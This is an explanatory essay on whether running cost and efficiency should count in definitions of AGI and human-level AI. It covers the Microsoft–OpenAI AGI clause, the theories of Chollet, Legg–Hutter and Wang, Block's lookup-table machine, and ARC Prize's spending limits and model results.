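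Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues object that a test aimed only at profit could encourage dangerous behaviour. The test has a budget in dollars, which is rare, but the budget is a cost condition only if the AI must pay for its own computing out of the $100,000.

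### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a definition of AGI had legal consequences. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology, but only until AGI was reached. The contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. It defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

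A later agreement reportedly added a profit threshold. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, about a 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Accounts differ on how this threshold related to the older wording. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra condition on top of outperforming humans at most valuable work. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a separate milestone called "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could declare based on profits.

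In either form, the threshold measured earnings. Profit depends on the AI's running cost, but also on its price, which depends on competition. Suppose a machine does a $50-an-hour job at a cost of $40, and its developer charges $49. The developer earns $9 an hour, and reaches $100 billion after about 11 billion hours, or 5.6 million full-time working years. If rivals with similar machines push the price down to $41, the developer earns $1 an hour and needs 50 million working years. The machine's abilities and running cost are the same in both cases. A narrow system that only chose advertisements might reach $100 billion sooner than either.

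Fletcher and Vu Khan add that it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to "generate" a profit. If a product's ordinary income and costs count, they argue, a product that keeps making money needs only enough time to reach the threshold, because its total profits keep growing. The reported wording required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have argued, before earning them, that it had reached AGI.

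In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. The definition of AGI stayed the same, according to a joint statement from February 2026 that Willison quotes.

Then, on 27 April 2026, the companies stopped making OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depend on AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence, no longer exclusive, runs through 2032. Quartz (2026) reports that the percentage is 20 and that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI to know what OpenAI owes. The companies replaced the profit threshold with fixed dates and a dollar cap, which are much easier to check,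 rather than with a new test of AGI.

### Two imagined systems

Imagine two systems. System A matches the best human expert at any task, works at the same speed, and costs $100,000 an hour. System B does most office tasks slightly worse than the people now paid to do them, and costs $1 an hour. Suppose also that A comes with whatever robot body a task requires, and that neither system needs a person to check its work.

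| Definition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | No: too expensive | No: not better than people |
| Full automation of labour | No: too expensive | No: not better than people |
| Superhuman coder | No: too expensive and too slow | No: not good or fast enough |
| Automated Coder | No: engineers do the same work for less | Possibly, if it can write software |
| TED-AI | Yes | No |
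| HLMI, AI Futures Project | Unclear: it equals the best humans but doesn't beat them | No |
| HLMI, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | Yes | Probably not: too narrow |
| Levels of AGI | Exceptional AGI | Emerging AGI at most |
| *A Definition of AGI* (score of 100%) | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| OpenAI's charter, judged on quality | Probably, but "outperform" is stronger than "match" | No |
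| OpenAI's charter, judged on value for money | No | Only if office tasks are most of the valuable work |
| Economic Turing Test | Yes, if the employer doesn't pay for the computing | Possibly |
| Modern Turing Test | No, if the $100,000 has to cover computing | Unlikely |
| $100 billion in profits | Very unlikely | Possibly |

The verdicts on System A mostly depend on cost. To meet the superhuman coder's numbers, the imagined company with 1,000 engineers would need 30,000 copies of A. These would cost $3 billion an hour, and the company's budget for them is $57,000 an hour. A would also struggle to earn a profit. Because it only matches people, a customer would pay $100,000 an hour for it only when no suitable expert was available for less. Two of the uncertain verdicts don't depend on cost. If A became very slightly better than the best experts, it would clearly meet the AI Futures Project's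 version of HLMI and the charter's definition judged on quality, but it would still fail the AI Impacts version.

System B fails most of the definitions on quality, whatever its price. The AI Impacts version of HLMI requires a machine to be both better and cheaper than human workers, so a low price can't make up for slightly worse work. Yet B would probably change offices far more than A would. If a clerk earns $25 an hour, B saves $24 on each hour of work. Suppose the share of hour-long tasks with a serious mistake is 5 percentage points higher for B than for the clerk. B is still cheaper overall unless each extra mistake costs more than $480 to fix. Mistakes in plenty of filing and scheduling would cost less than that, though mistakes in drafting contracts might cost more.

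AI Impacts raised this problem with an example about hairdressers. Suppose AI replaces all hairdressers by giving haircuts that are slightly worse in some ways but very cheap. If this AI doesn't count as human-level, machines could replace everybody without human-level AI ever arriving. If it does count, it is hard to know where to stop, because many ordinary machines already make things that buyers prefer to what a person would make. A company may even pay more for a microscope than for an employee, but nobody thinks this makes the microscope human-level. The definitions that B might meet, such as the Automated Coder and the Economic Turing Test, all depend on what a buyer would choose, and buyers accept worse work if it is cheap enough.

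If the price of System A fell a thousandfold, to $100 an hour, the system would be cheaper than many surgeons and lawyers, and employers would want it for a lot of highly paid work. It would still not be an HLMI in the AI Impacts sense, because clerks and cleaners would cost less. It would not be a superhuman coder either, because it would be 30 times too slow and, at the imagined company, more than 1,500 times too expensive. The AI Futures Project would already have called it AGI at $100,000 an hour.

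## Whether efficiency is part of intelligence itself

Some researchers argue that a system that succeeds only by using enormous resources isn't intelligent, even if somebody can easily afford to run it. This objection is more basic than that of an employer who turns down a machine only because it costs $100,000 an hour. If the researchers are right, a definition of human-level AI needs some limit on resources, whatever employers are willing to pay.

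The most detailed theory behind this view comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher whose puzzles became the basis of the ARC Prize. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills. A developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or by training it on unlimited examples. Similarly, a student who has memorised last year's exam will score full marks if the questions are repeated, but that doesn't show how they would handle a new question. For Chollet, a system is intelligent to the extent that it acquires new skills efficiently, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since.

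The idea is older than AI. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote the psychologist H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". They add that people who define intelligence this way may disagree with others about whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster, but the adult can do more. Most milestones for human-level AI depend on what a machine can do. A system that could learn like a gifted child but hadn't yet learned anything could be highly intelligent in Chollet's sense and unable to do any job.

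### What Chollet's formula measures

Chollet also put the theory into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*I* = average over *T* of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p*<sub>*C*</sub> × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

*T* is a task, and the average covers every task in the *scope*, the range of tasks used to measure the system's intelligence. For a human-like AGI, the scope is roughly everything people can learn to do. *θ* is the level of skill the system must reach, and *ω* is how much the assessor values reaching it. *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and *p*<sub>*C*</sub> is its probability. Only curricula that bring the system to the required level add to the total.

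The other three terms are fractions of the same quantity, the length of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough:

- *P*, for priors, is the share of this solution that the system already contained before training.
- *E*, for experience, is the share that training supplied as new and relevant information. Irrelevant data, or repetition of what the system already knows, adds nothing.
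- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share that someone would still lack after finding the simplest program that does best on the training examples. If that program already handles the real task, *GD* is zero, and learning the task adds nothing to the score.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first starts with 10% of the solution and gets another 20% from experience, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. Developers built 70% of the solution into the second, which also gets 20% from experience, so it scores 0.6 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.67, a third of the first system's score. These numbers are invented, and nobody could calculate exact ones for a real system, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task.

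None of the terms in Chollet's formula is an amount of money, time or energy. The length of a program doesn't depend on how long it takes to run, so the formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy, but only as possible additions to the definition. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a game equally well from the same three examples, they get the same score, even if one uses a cent's worth of electricity and the other $10 million worth.

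Chollet's formula could even favour brute force. A short program could test every possible rule internally until it found one that fit the examples. It would start with little knowledge and might need very few examples, so it could score highly even if the search took a thousand years. Anyone who thinks such a program isn't intelligent needs a reason from outside the formula.

Chollet did not present this as the "one true definition" of intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently shows intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by the word can be reduced to it. That seems right, because people also call a chess champion intelligent for playing brilliantly, without asking how many games the champion had to study.

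### From information to money

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition doesn't specify which resources the system must use efficiently. ARC Prize's overview of its puzzles, *ARC-AGI Series*, names prior knowledge and experience, the same two resources as in Chollet's formula. It also rejects the idea that AGI means automating most economically valuable work, because a developer can buy skill at particular tasks. To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, the puzzles rely only on concepts that people have at birth or acquire very early in life. If only prior knowledge and experience matter, a system that costs $100,000 an hour to run can be an AGI, provided that it needs no more of either than a person does to learn the same skills.

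ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page sets a broader standard, which counts how efficiently a system uses its abilities as well as how efficiently it acquires them. ARC Prize argues that exhaustive search could eventually solve the puzzles but "would not represent true intelligence". It therefore began to report what each system cost to run, and chose money as the measure because it was the easiest resource to compare between people and machines.

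Money is a rather poor measure of the resources in Chollet's theory. The cost of running a model on a test leaves out the cost of training, which is one of the two places where a developer can buy skill. If a developer trained a model on millions of very similar puzzles, the model would probably need less computation to solve the next one. It would then look more efficient in dollars, but it would get a lower score under Chollet's formula because it started with more of the solution.

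It is also unclear which human cost to compare with a machine's running cost. The ARC Prize paid people who took its newest test $115 for a 90-minute session, plus a bonus for each completed game. Excluding bonuses, that is about $12.78 per game attempted. ARC Prize thinks that most of this paid for people's time and willingness to take part, and that the energy used by the brain is a closer equivalent of what a computer uses. At household electricity prices, that energy would cost about 0.067 cents per game. The first measure of human cost is about 19,000 times the second, and Chollet's theory doesn't determine which to use.

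The same test measures action efficiency, the number of moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game compared with a person. This is much closer to what Chollet meant by experience than cost is, and a system can be efficient by this measure but expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, although every run of the test cost more than $17,000.

### The machine that looks everything up

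The thought experiment that best supports a resource limit involves a machine that does no thinking. It builds on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner, and a machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell it from a person. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose builders had stored a sensible reply to everything the judge might type at every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. The replies might be those that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and sends the stored reply.

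Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, considers the strongest argument against treating the Turing test as proof of intelligence to be Block's imagined machine, which answers by looking up stored replies. The machine would pass the test, but it would be no more intelligent than a telephone relaying a person's words. If so, intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its answers.

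An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine, because its table would be too large. English carries about one bit per letter for a human reader, according to Legg and Hutter. At a thousand letters a minute, there are about 2<sup>1000</sup>, or 10<sup>301</sup>, different one-minute conversations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), cites an upper limit of roughly 10<sup>122</sup> bits for any process that anyone could observe. The table would exceed that limit after about 25 seconds of conversation. Shieber, using different assumptions, also got less than a minute.

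Block had anticipated this reply and considered amending the definition of intelligence to require that a system avoid an "exponential explosion of search". Shieber points out that the storage in Block's machine grows exponentially, not the search. He argues that forbidding exponential storage amounts to forbidding the machine to memorise all its answers in advance.

Shieber then argues that an ordinary Turing test can check for this without anyone looking inside the machine. Suppose a system can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible prompts. If a judge picks 100 prompts at random, the system has less than a 1-in-500 chance of responding sensibly to more than 75 of them, and the chance quickly becomes negligible with more prompts. A good result is therefore very strong evidence of a general ability. Block's table would have that ability too, but it can't fit in the universe,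 so a machine that passes a long test must produce its replies some other way. Shieber concludes only that Block's argument gives no reason to doubt that the machine is intelligent.

According to Aaronson, some philosophers go further and argue that a program small enough to exist could hold a conversation only if it contained something like concepts, learning and reasoning, because otherwise nobody could explain how it managed with so little storage. If they are right, a program that passes the test is intelligent *because* it is compact, so a giant table with exactly the same answers would not be intelligent. Aaronson found the idea extremely interesting but was reluctant to endorse it.

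Even if this idea is right, it doesn't support a limit on running costs. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a lookup table uses a vast amount of memory to minimize computation. Almost all the expense of Block's machine would come from compiling and storing the table. If somebody else paid for that, each reply might cost next to nothing, and the machine would easily meet a condition that counted only the computation for each answer.

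### Unlimited resources and insufficient resources

Legg and Hutter would call Block's machine intelligent. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the formal version is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, which can be anything from guessing coin tosses to playing chess. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, at most 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 counts for about a millionth. An agent gets a high total only by doing well in many environments. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess,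 would score very low because it could only play chess.

The formula does not penalize computation. Legg and Hutter accept that Block's table would be "absurdly inefficient", but say they don't care, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and every possible future before each action, would get the highest possible score. The definition therefore goes further than ignoring running costs, because no computer could run its ideal system exactly, whatever the budget.

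Legg and Hutter argue that a resource limit in a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every system is already subject to them and the definition needn't mention them. If they aren't, and somebody discovers a much more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. Nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was much smaller.

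The argument about the rat is more convincing. The argument that offers a choice between "superfluous" and "wrong" overlooks limits that differ from one system to another. Physics allows both a machine that costs $50 an hour to run and one that costs $100,000, so the fact that resources are finite doesn't settle whether we should treat the two alike. But if we don't rate a rat as more intelligent for having a small brain, it is hard to see why we should rate a machine as less intelligent for having a large electricity bill when it performs just as well as a cheaper one.

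This position overlaps with Chollet's because both formulas measure how efficiently an agent learns from experience, and neither accounts for computation. Legg and Hutter note that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, and they agree that succeeding in the very long run by trying a vast number of solutions might take little intelligence. An agent can lose reward by making mistakes in the environment while it learns, but not by making the same mistakes in an internal simulation.

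Pei Wang, another AI researcher, does include limited resources in the definition. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that every real system has finite hardware, which limits how much data it can store and how fast it can process that data. An intelligent system must be able to work within those limits and cope with problems that arrive at any time, often with a deadline, and that may be unlike any it has met before.

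This definition requires a system to cope with scarcity, but not to be cheap. A data centre the size of a town could qualify if it faced more problems than it could fully work out and handled them sensibly. A pocket calculator costs almost nothing to run but doesn't qualify, because it follows the same fixed procedure every time. Block's machine fails because it never has to adapt, not because of its size. Its builders gave it everything it would need for an hour's conversation.

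In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in Wang's definition of intelligence. They argue that this would better match how people talk about the intelligence of animals and human experts. It would also move the definition a little closer to Legg and Hutter's.

### The argument, step by step

The case against calling an extremely expensive system intelligent can be set out in four steps:

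1. Right answers aren't enough for intelligence. How a system arrives at them also matters.
2. Block's machine isn't intelligent because it uses far more resources than an intelligent system would need.
3. An AI that succeeds only at enormous expense has the same fault.
4. So that AI isn't intelligent, and can't be human-level, whatever its answers are like.

Legg and Hutter reject Block's claim that the method matters, while Shieber thinks Block is right in principle. The disagreement has no practical consequences for Block's own example, because nobody will ever meet a machine that holds an hour's conversation by looking up every reply.

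The weakest step is the explanation of what is wrong with the machine. If memory were free and the whole table cost a cent, the machine would still produce its answers in the same way, and anyone who thought it unintelligent before would presumably still think so. It seems to lack any ability to work out an answer that somebody hasn't already supplied. Its enormous size is a sign of this, because only a system that memorises everything would need so much storage. But size is useful mainly when there's no better evidence. With real systems there is, because a tester can give them problems that their developers couldn't have anticipated, which is what the ARC puzzles are for.

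Making physical efficiency part of the test has another odd result, which is that a program could score higher without changing at all. *Can machines think efficiently?* (Winchell, 2025) proposes a Turing test that also counts the energy spent on answering the questions, in order to connect the abstract problem of thinking with the reality of finite resources. Energy is worth measuring, but moving a program to a more efficient chip would raise its score on this test even though it gave the same answers by the same steps. It is more natural to say that the hardware had improved than that the program had become more intelligent.

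An expensive AI differs from Block's machine, which is impossible to build. At a thousand letters a minute, each extra second of conversation makes the machine's table about 100,000 times larger. AI Impacts' hypothetical ten-billion-dollar clerk costs 200,000 times as much as a human one, but better chips and cheaper models could close a gap like that in a decade or two. Aaronson thinks philosophers can learn more from the difference between polynomial and exponential growth than from small fixed gaps, such as that between *n* steps and 2*n*, which depend too much on the details of technology. Doubling the length of a problem multiplies the number of steps by a roughly fixed amount, such as four or eight, if growth is polynomial, but roughly squares it if growth is exponential.

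So the total computation a system uses is less informative than how fast that amount grows as problems get longer. The agents in AISI's research needed millions of tokens for an hour-long task. If token use grew as Block's table does, a system that needed a thousand tokens for a minute would need 10<sup>180</sup> for an hour. AlphaCode looks more like brute force, because doubling its success rate to about 30% took a million attempts instead of a thousand. If that pattern continued, reaching 60% would take a billion attempts. A system that can make progress only in this way could reasonably be called less intelligent, even if a billion attempts came to cost only a dollar.

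Expensive people are a problem for the argument too. Somebody whose medical care costs $10 million a year is no less intelligent for it, and neither is a mathematician who takes ten years over a proof that a colleague could finish in one. A defender could answer that the medical bill doesn't pay for the patient's thinking, whereas an AI's computing bill does pay for the AI's. The slow mathematician is harder to explain. We might call the colleague quicker or more talented, but we wouldn't say that the slower one lacked human-level intelligence. Our judgement does change if the method is crude enough. Someone who solved crosswords by trying every combination of letters until the words fitted wouldn't seem clever at crosswords, even if they worked for free.

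Another common objection is that the comparison leaves out most of the time and resources that went into producing human intelligence. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, and parents and schools then spend about two decades preparing each person for work. Chollet's theory accounts for some of this by counting whatever evolution built into the brain, and whatever a person learned before meeting the task, as prior knowledge. The formula leaves out only what it took to acquire that knowledge, and it leaves out what it took to train an AI in the same way.

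The objection is weaker than it sounds when costs are compared in dollars. If raising and educating a person costs $400,000, and that person then works for 80,000 hours, upbringing adds $5 an hour. The cost of evolution, however large, is spread over everyone who has ever lived. Including these costs could change the verdict on a machine that costs slightly more than a person, but not on one that costs $100,000 an hour.

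Even someone who accepted all four steps would have no reason to set the limit at what a human costs. The argument is about vast expenditure, and a machine that costs 10% more than the person it replaces isn't vastly expensive. A wage also doesn't measure the effort of thinking, because it depends partly on how many other people can do the work and how much employers want it done. If translators' pay fell by half, a translation machine might no longer meet a cost condition, but it would understand both languages as well as before.

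## How the ARC Prize has measured and limited cost

ARC Prize, a nonprofit founded in 2024 by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, has had to turn the idea that intelligence includes efficiency into rules that a tester can apply. It runs a yearly competition for open-source systems, also tests commercial models, and publishes what the tests cost.

In the ARC Prize's first two sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. People need on average about 30 seconds per task in the first set and about 300 seconds in the second, according to the ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a third set made up of small video games.

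Human scores on ARC tasks depend on who is tested. Two testers who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved. But the human panel averaged 60%, at a cost of $17 a task, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*. A machine that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-2 has beaten the average tester but not the testers as a group, who together solved every task.

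### The spending limits

Brute force can solve some of these puzzles. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and Chollet later wrote that simple enumeration could solve up to 50%. A test that ignored spending would therefore reward brute force, which Chollet considers unintelligent.

Under ARC Prize's testing policy, no single run on the Semi-Private set (the hidden tasks it uses for commercial models) may cost more than $10,000. ARC Prize calculates the cost from public retail prices and doesn't count the cost of training. Outside teams that want a verified score face the same ceiling on running costs and a 12-hour time limit, but no limit on training costs.

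Knoop has given two reasons for the limit, according to a summary of an interview by TBPN Digest (2026). The limit stops AI companies from overwhelming the test with computing power, and an AGI that cost $50 million per prompt to reproduce an hour of human labour wouldn't be economically useful. The second reason concerns usefulness rather than intelligence, since the $50 million system, as described in the summary, would still be an AGI.

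A system could stay well within the flat $10,000 limit while costing far more than a person. On ARC-AGI-1, the limit allowed $100 for each of the 100 Semi-Private tasks, about 20 times the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize paid people to solve them. On ARC-AGI-2, it allowed $83 for each of the 120 Semi-Private tasks, about five times the human cost of $17.

The competition itself, which runs on the machine-learning site Kaggle, is much stricter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gave the Kaggle budget as $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task, a fortieth of what the human panel cost. Entries also had no internet access, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT. ARC Prize required a score of 85% to win the 2025 Grand Prize of $700,000. A winner would have beaten the average tester by 25 percentage points within that budget, which is much harder than matching human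 performance at human cost.

Nobody came close to 85% in 2025. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the winning entry scored 24% at $0.20 a task. The best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20, and an outside team's system built on another commercial model scored 54% at $30. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85%, and the best of them reached 91.25%.

### The o3 preview and its three prices

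In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two settings, which OpenAI chose. In the low setting, o3 produced 6 samples (separate attempts) for each of the 100 Semi-Private tasks in ARC-AGI-1, used 33.5 million tokens, and scored 75.7%. In the high setting, it produced 1,024 samples per task, used 5.7 billion tokens and roughly 172 times as much computation, and scored 87.5%. Both scores were far above the 5% that GPT-4o had scored earlier that year, but OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

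The low setting cost less than $10,000, so it took first place on the public leaderboard, while the high setting did not qualify. Because a model's score could now depend so heavily on spending, ARC Prize required every reported result to include its cost.

OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from other models' prices, and it twice changed which prices it used. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize found that the released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

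| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Low setting, per task | High setting, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $17–20 | not published |
| March 2025 (price of o1-pro) | about $600 | $200 | $20,000 |
| December 2025 (price of o3-pro) | $80 | $26.80 | $4,560 |

The first row is based on a figure that Willison copied at the time in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*: $6,677 for 400 public tasks, or about $17 each. Those tasks used 111 million tokens, which works out to $60 per million. At that price, the 100 Semi-Private tasks cost about $2,010, or $20 each.

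All three estimates are for the same run, with the same tokens and answers. In each, the low setting cost more than a person, about four times as much in the first estimate, 40 times in the second and five times in the third. Whether the run was within the rules depends on which estimate is used. At the March 2025 price it cost about $20,100, twice the limit, so the model that had taken first place would not have qualified.

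The estimates for the high setting are less certain. The $20,000 figure comes from ARC Prize's paper on ARC-AGI-2, but multiplying the number of tokens by o1-pro's price gives about $34,000. ARC Prize also seems to have missed one line when it last updated its table of results. The low setting on the public tasks is still listed at $167 a task, which implies the old price of $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million, it would be about $22 a task.

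The high setting cost about $453,000 more than the low one and solved about 12 more tasks, so each additional task cost about $38,000. Even with 1,024 samples, the model failed about 9% of the public tasks, which ARC Prize describes as straightforward for humans. The preview therefore hadn't reached human level on these puzzles, even at the highest spending anyone had tried. Its score was still rising with spending, though, so it might have reached that level with more.

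### How the price fell

In December 2025, ARC Prize announced that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same test for $11.64 a task. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the corresponding results for one of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The last column of this table shows the cost ratio, based on the $5 per task that ARC Prize paid people.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | Cost ratio |
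|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, low setting | 75.7% | $26.80 | 5.4 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, high setting | 87.5% | $4,560 | 912 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 2.3 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 | 0.13 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 91.5% | $0.91 | 0.18 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, max effort | 92.5% | $2.33 | 0.47 |

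The price of a score of about 88% fell roughly 6,800-fold in less than eighteen months. Epoch AI's estimate of a five- to tenfold fall each year implies a 10- to 30-fold fall over the same period. Most of the difference comes from the starting point, the high setting of the o3 preview, where the last few points cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Measured from the low setting, the price fell 40-fold while the score rose by 12 points, which is still somewhat faster than Epoch AI's estimate.

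Part of the fall in inference cost may also reflect a shift of cost to training, which the test doesn't count. ARC Prize believes that newer models have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The model then has much less to work out during the test. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched colours to the numbers that ARC puzzles use for them, although nobody had told it the numbers or mentioned ARC.

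The human price is also doubtful. Five dollars for a 30-second task is $600 an hour, so most of the money must have paid for something other than the time spent solving puzzles. In its later tests, ARC Prize paid people $115 per 90-minute session, or 64 cents for 30 seconds. Opus 4.8's cheapest run costs slightly more than that, but only a seventh of the $5 per-task price.

On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.8 was both better and cheaper than the average tester, whichever way the human cost is calculated. It scored 62% for $1.68 a task and 72% for $2.74, while five minutes of a tester's time at the same hourly rate costs $6.39 and the human panel actually cost $17. It still scored well below the testers as a group. By November 2026 the best score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and several models had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than either of the two original human testers.

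### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with 135 games, of which 55 make up the Semi-Private set. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then use this knowledge on later levels that combine several ideas. The games wait for the player to move, so fast reflexes don't help.

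ARC Prize scores these games by action efficiency, and it counts anything that affects the game as a move. Reasoning, retries inside the model and the use of software tools don't count. If *h* is the median number of moves among the people who completed a level and *a* is the number the AI took, its score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

up to a cap a little above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the median person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The squaring punishes blind trial and error heavily. ARC Prize stops a run on any level after five times the human number of moves, by which point the AI could earn at most 4%.

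Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. Suppose an AI takes as many moves as the median person on each of the first three levels, takes twice as many on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The overall score is the average across all the games.

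ARC Prize originally compared the AI with the second-best person on each level. It switched to the median because one person's lucky early choice could set the standard, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The median covers only people who finished the level, and many didn't. In the 25 public games, 145 of 342 human attempts (42%) ended in a complete solution. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game solved it.

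The paper argues that the number of moves a system makes can stand in for several resources: data, time, computation and the risk of a serious mistake. This holds fairly well for data and risk, since every move reveals something and might lose the game. It doesn't hold for computation, because a system could simulate a million possible futures before making a move, and ARC Prize would count only that one move. A high score therefore doesn't limit what a system costs to run, and ARC Prize still plots cost on the other axis of its leaderboard.

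When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% at a cost of about $10,000. The best score had reached 30% by late July, and on 2 September ARC Prize listed GPT-6 at 99.95%.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's result depends heavily on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and returns its moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record of a long game.

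The second arrangement followed a dispute with OpenAI, which had argued that ARC Prize's settings disadvantaged an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder. Software written specifically for ARC games is still not allowed.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. These are the best-scoring run in each and the two extremes of effort, with the cost divided by the 55 games:

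| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Total cost | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 35.2% | $49,791 | $905 |
| Standard | max | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 |
| Provider Adapter | none | 96.7% | $23,457 | $426 |
| Provider Adapter | high | 99.9% | $18,817 | $342 |
| Provider Adapter | max | 98.6% | $17,332 | $315 |

The runs at max effort were the cheapest in both harnesses, even though more reasoning usually costs more. This is probably because a model that plans well finishes in fewer moves, and every move uses tokens because the model has to process the game again. When a system acts in a series of steps, less reasoning can raise the total cost.

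In its max run in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. This was a different run from the one that scored 99.9%. ARC Prize found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

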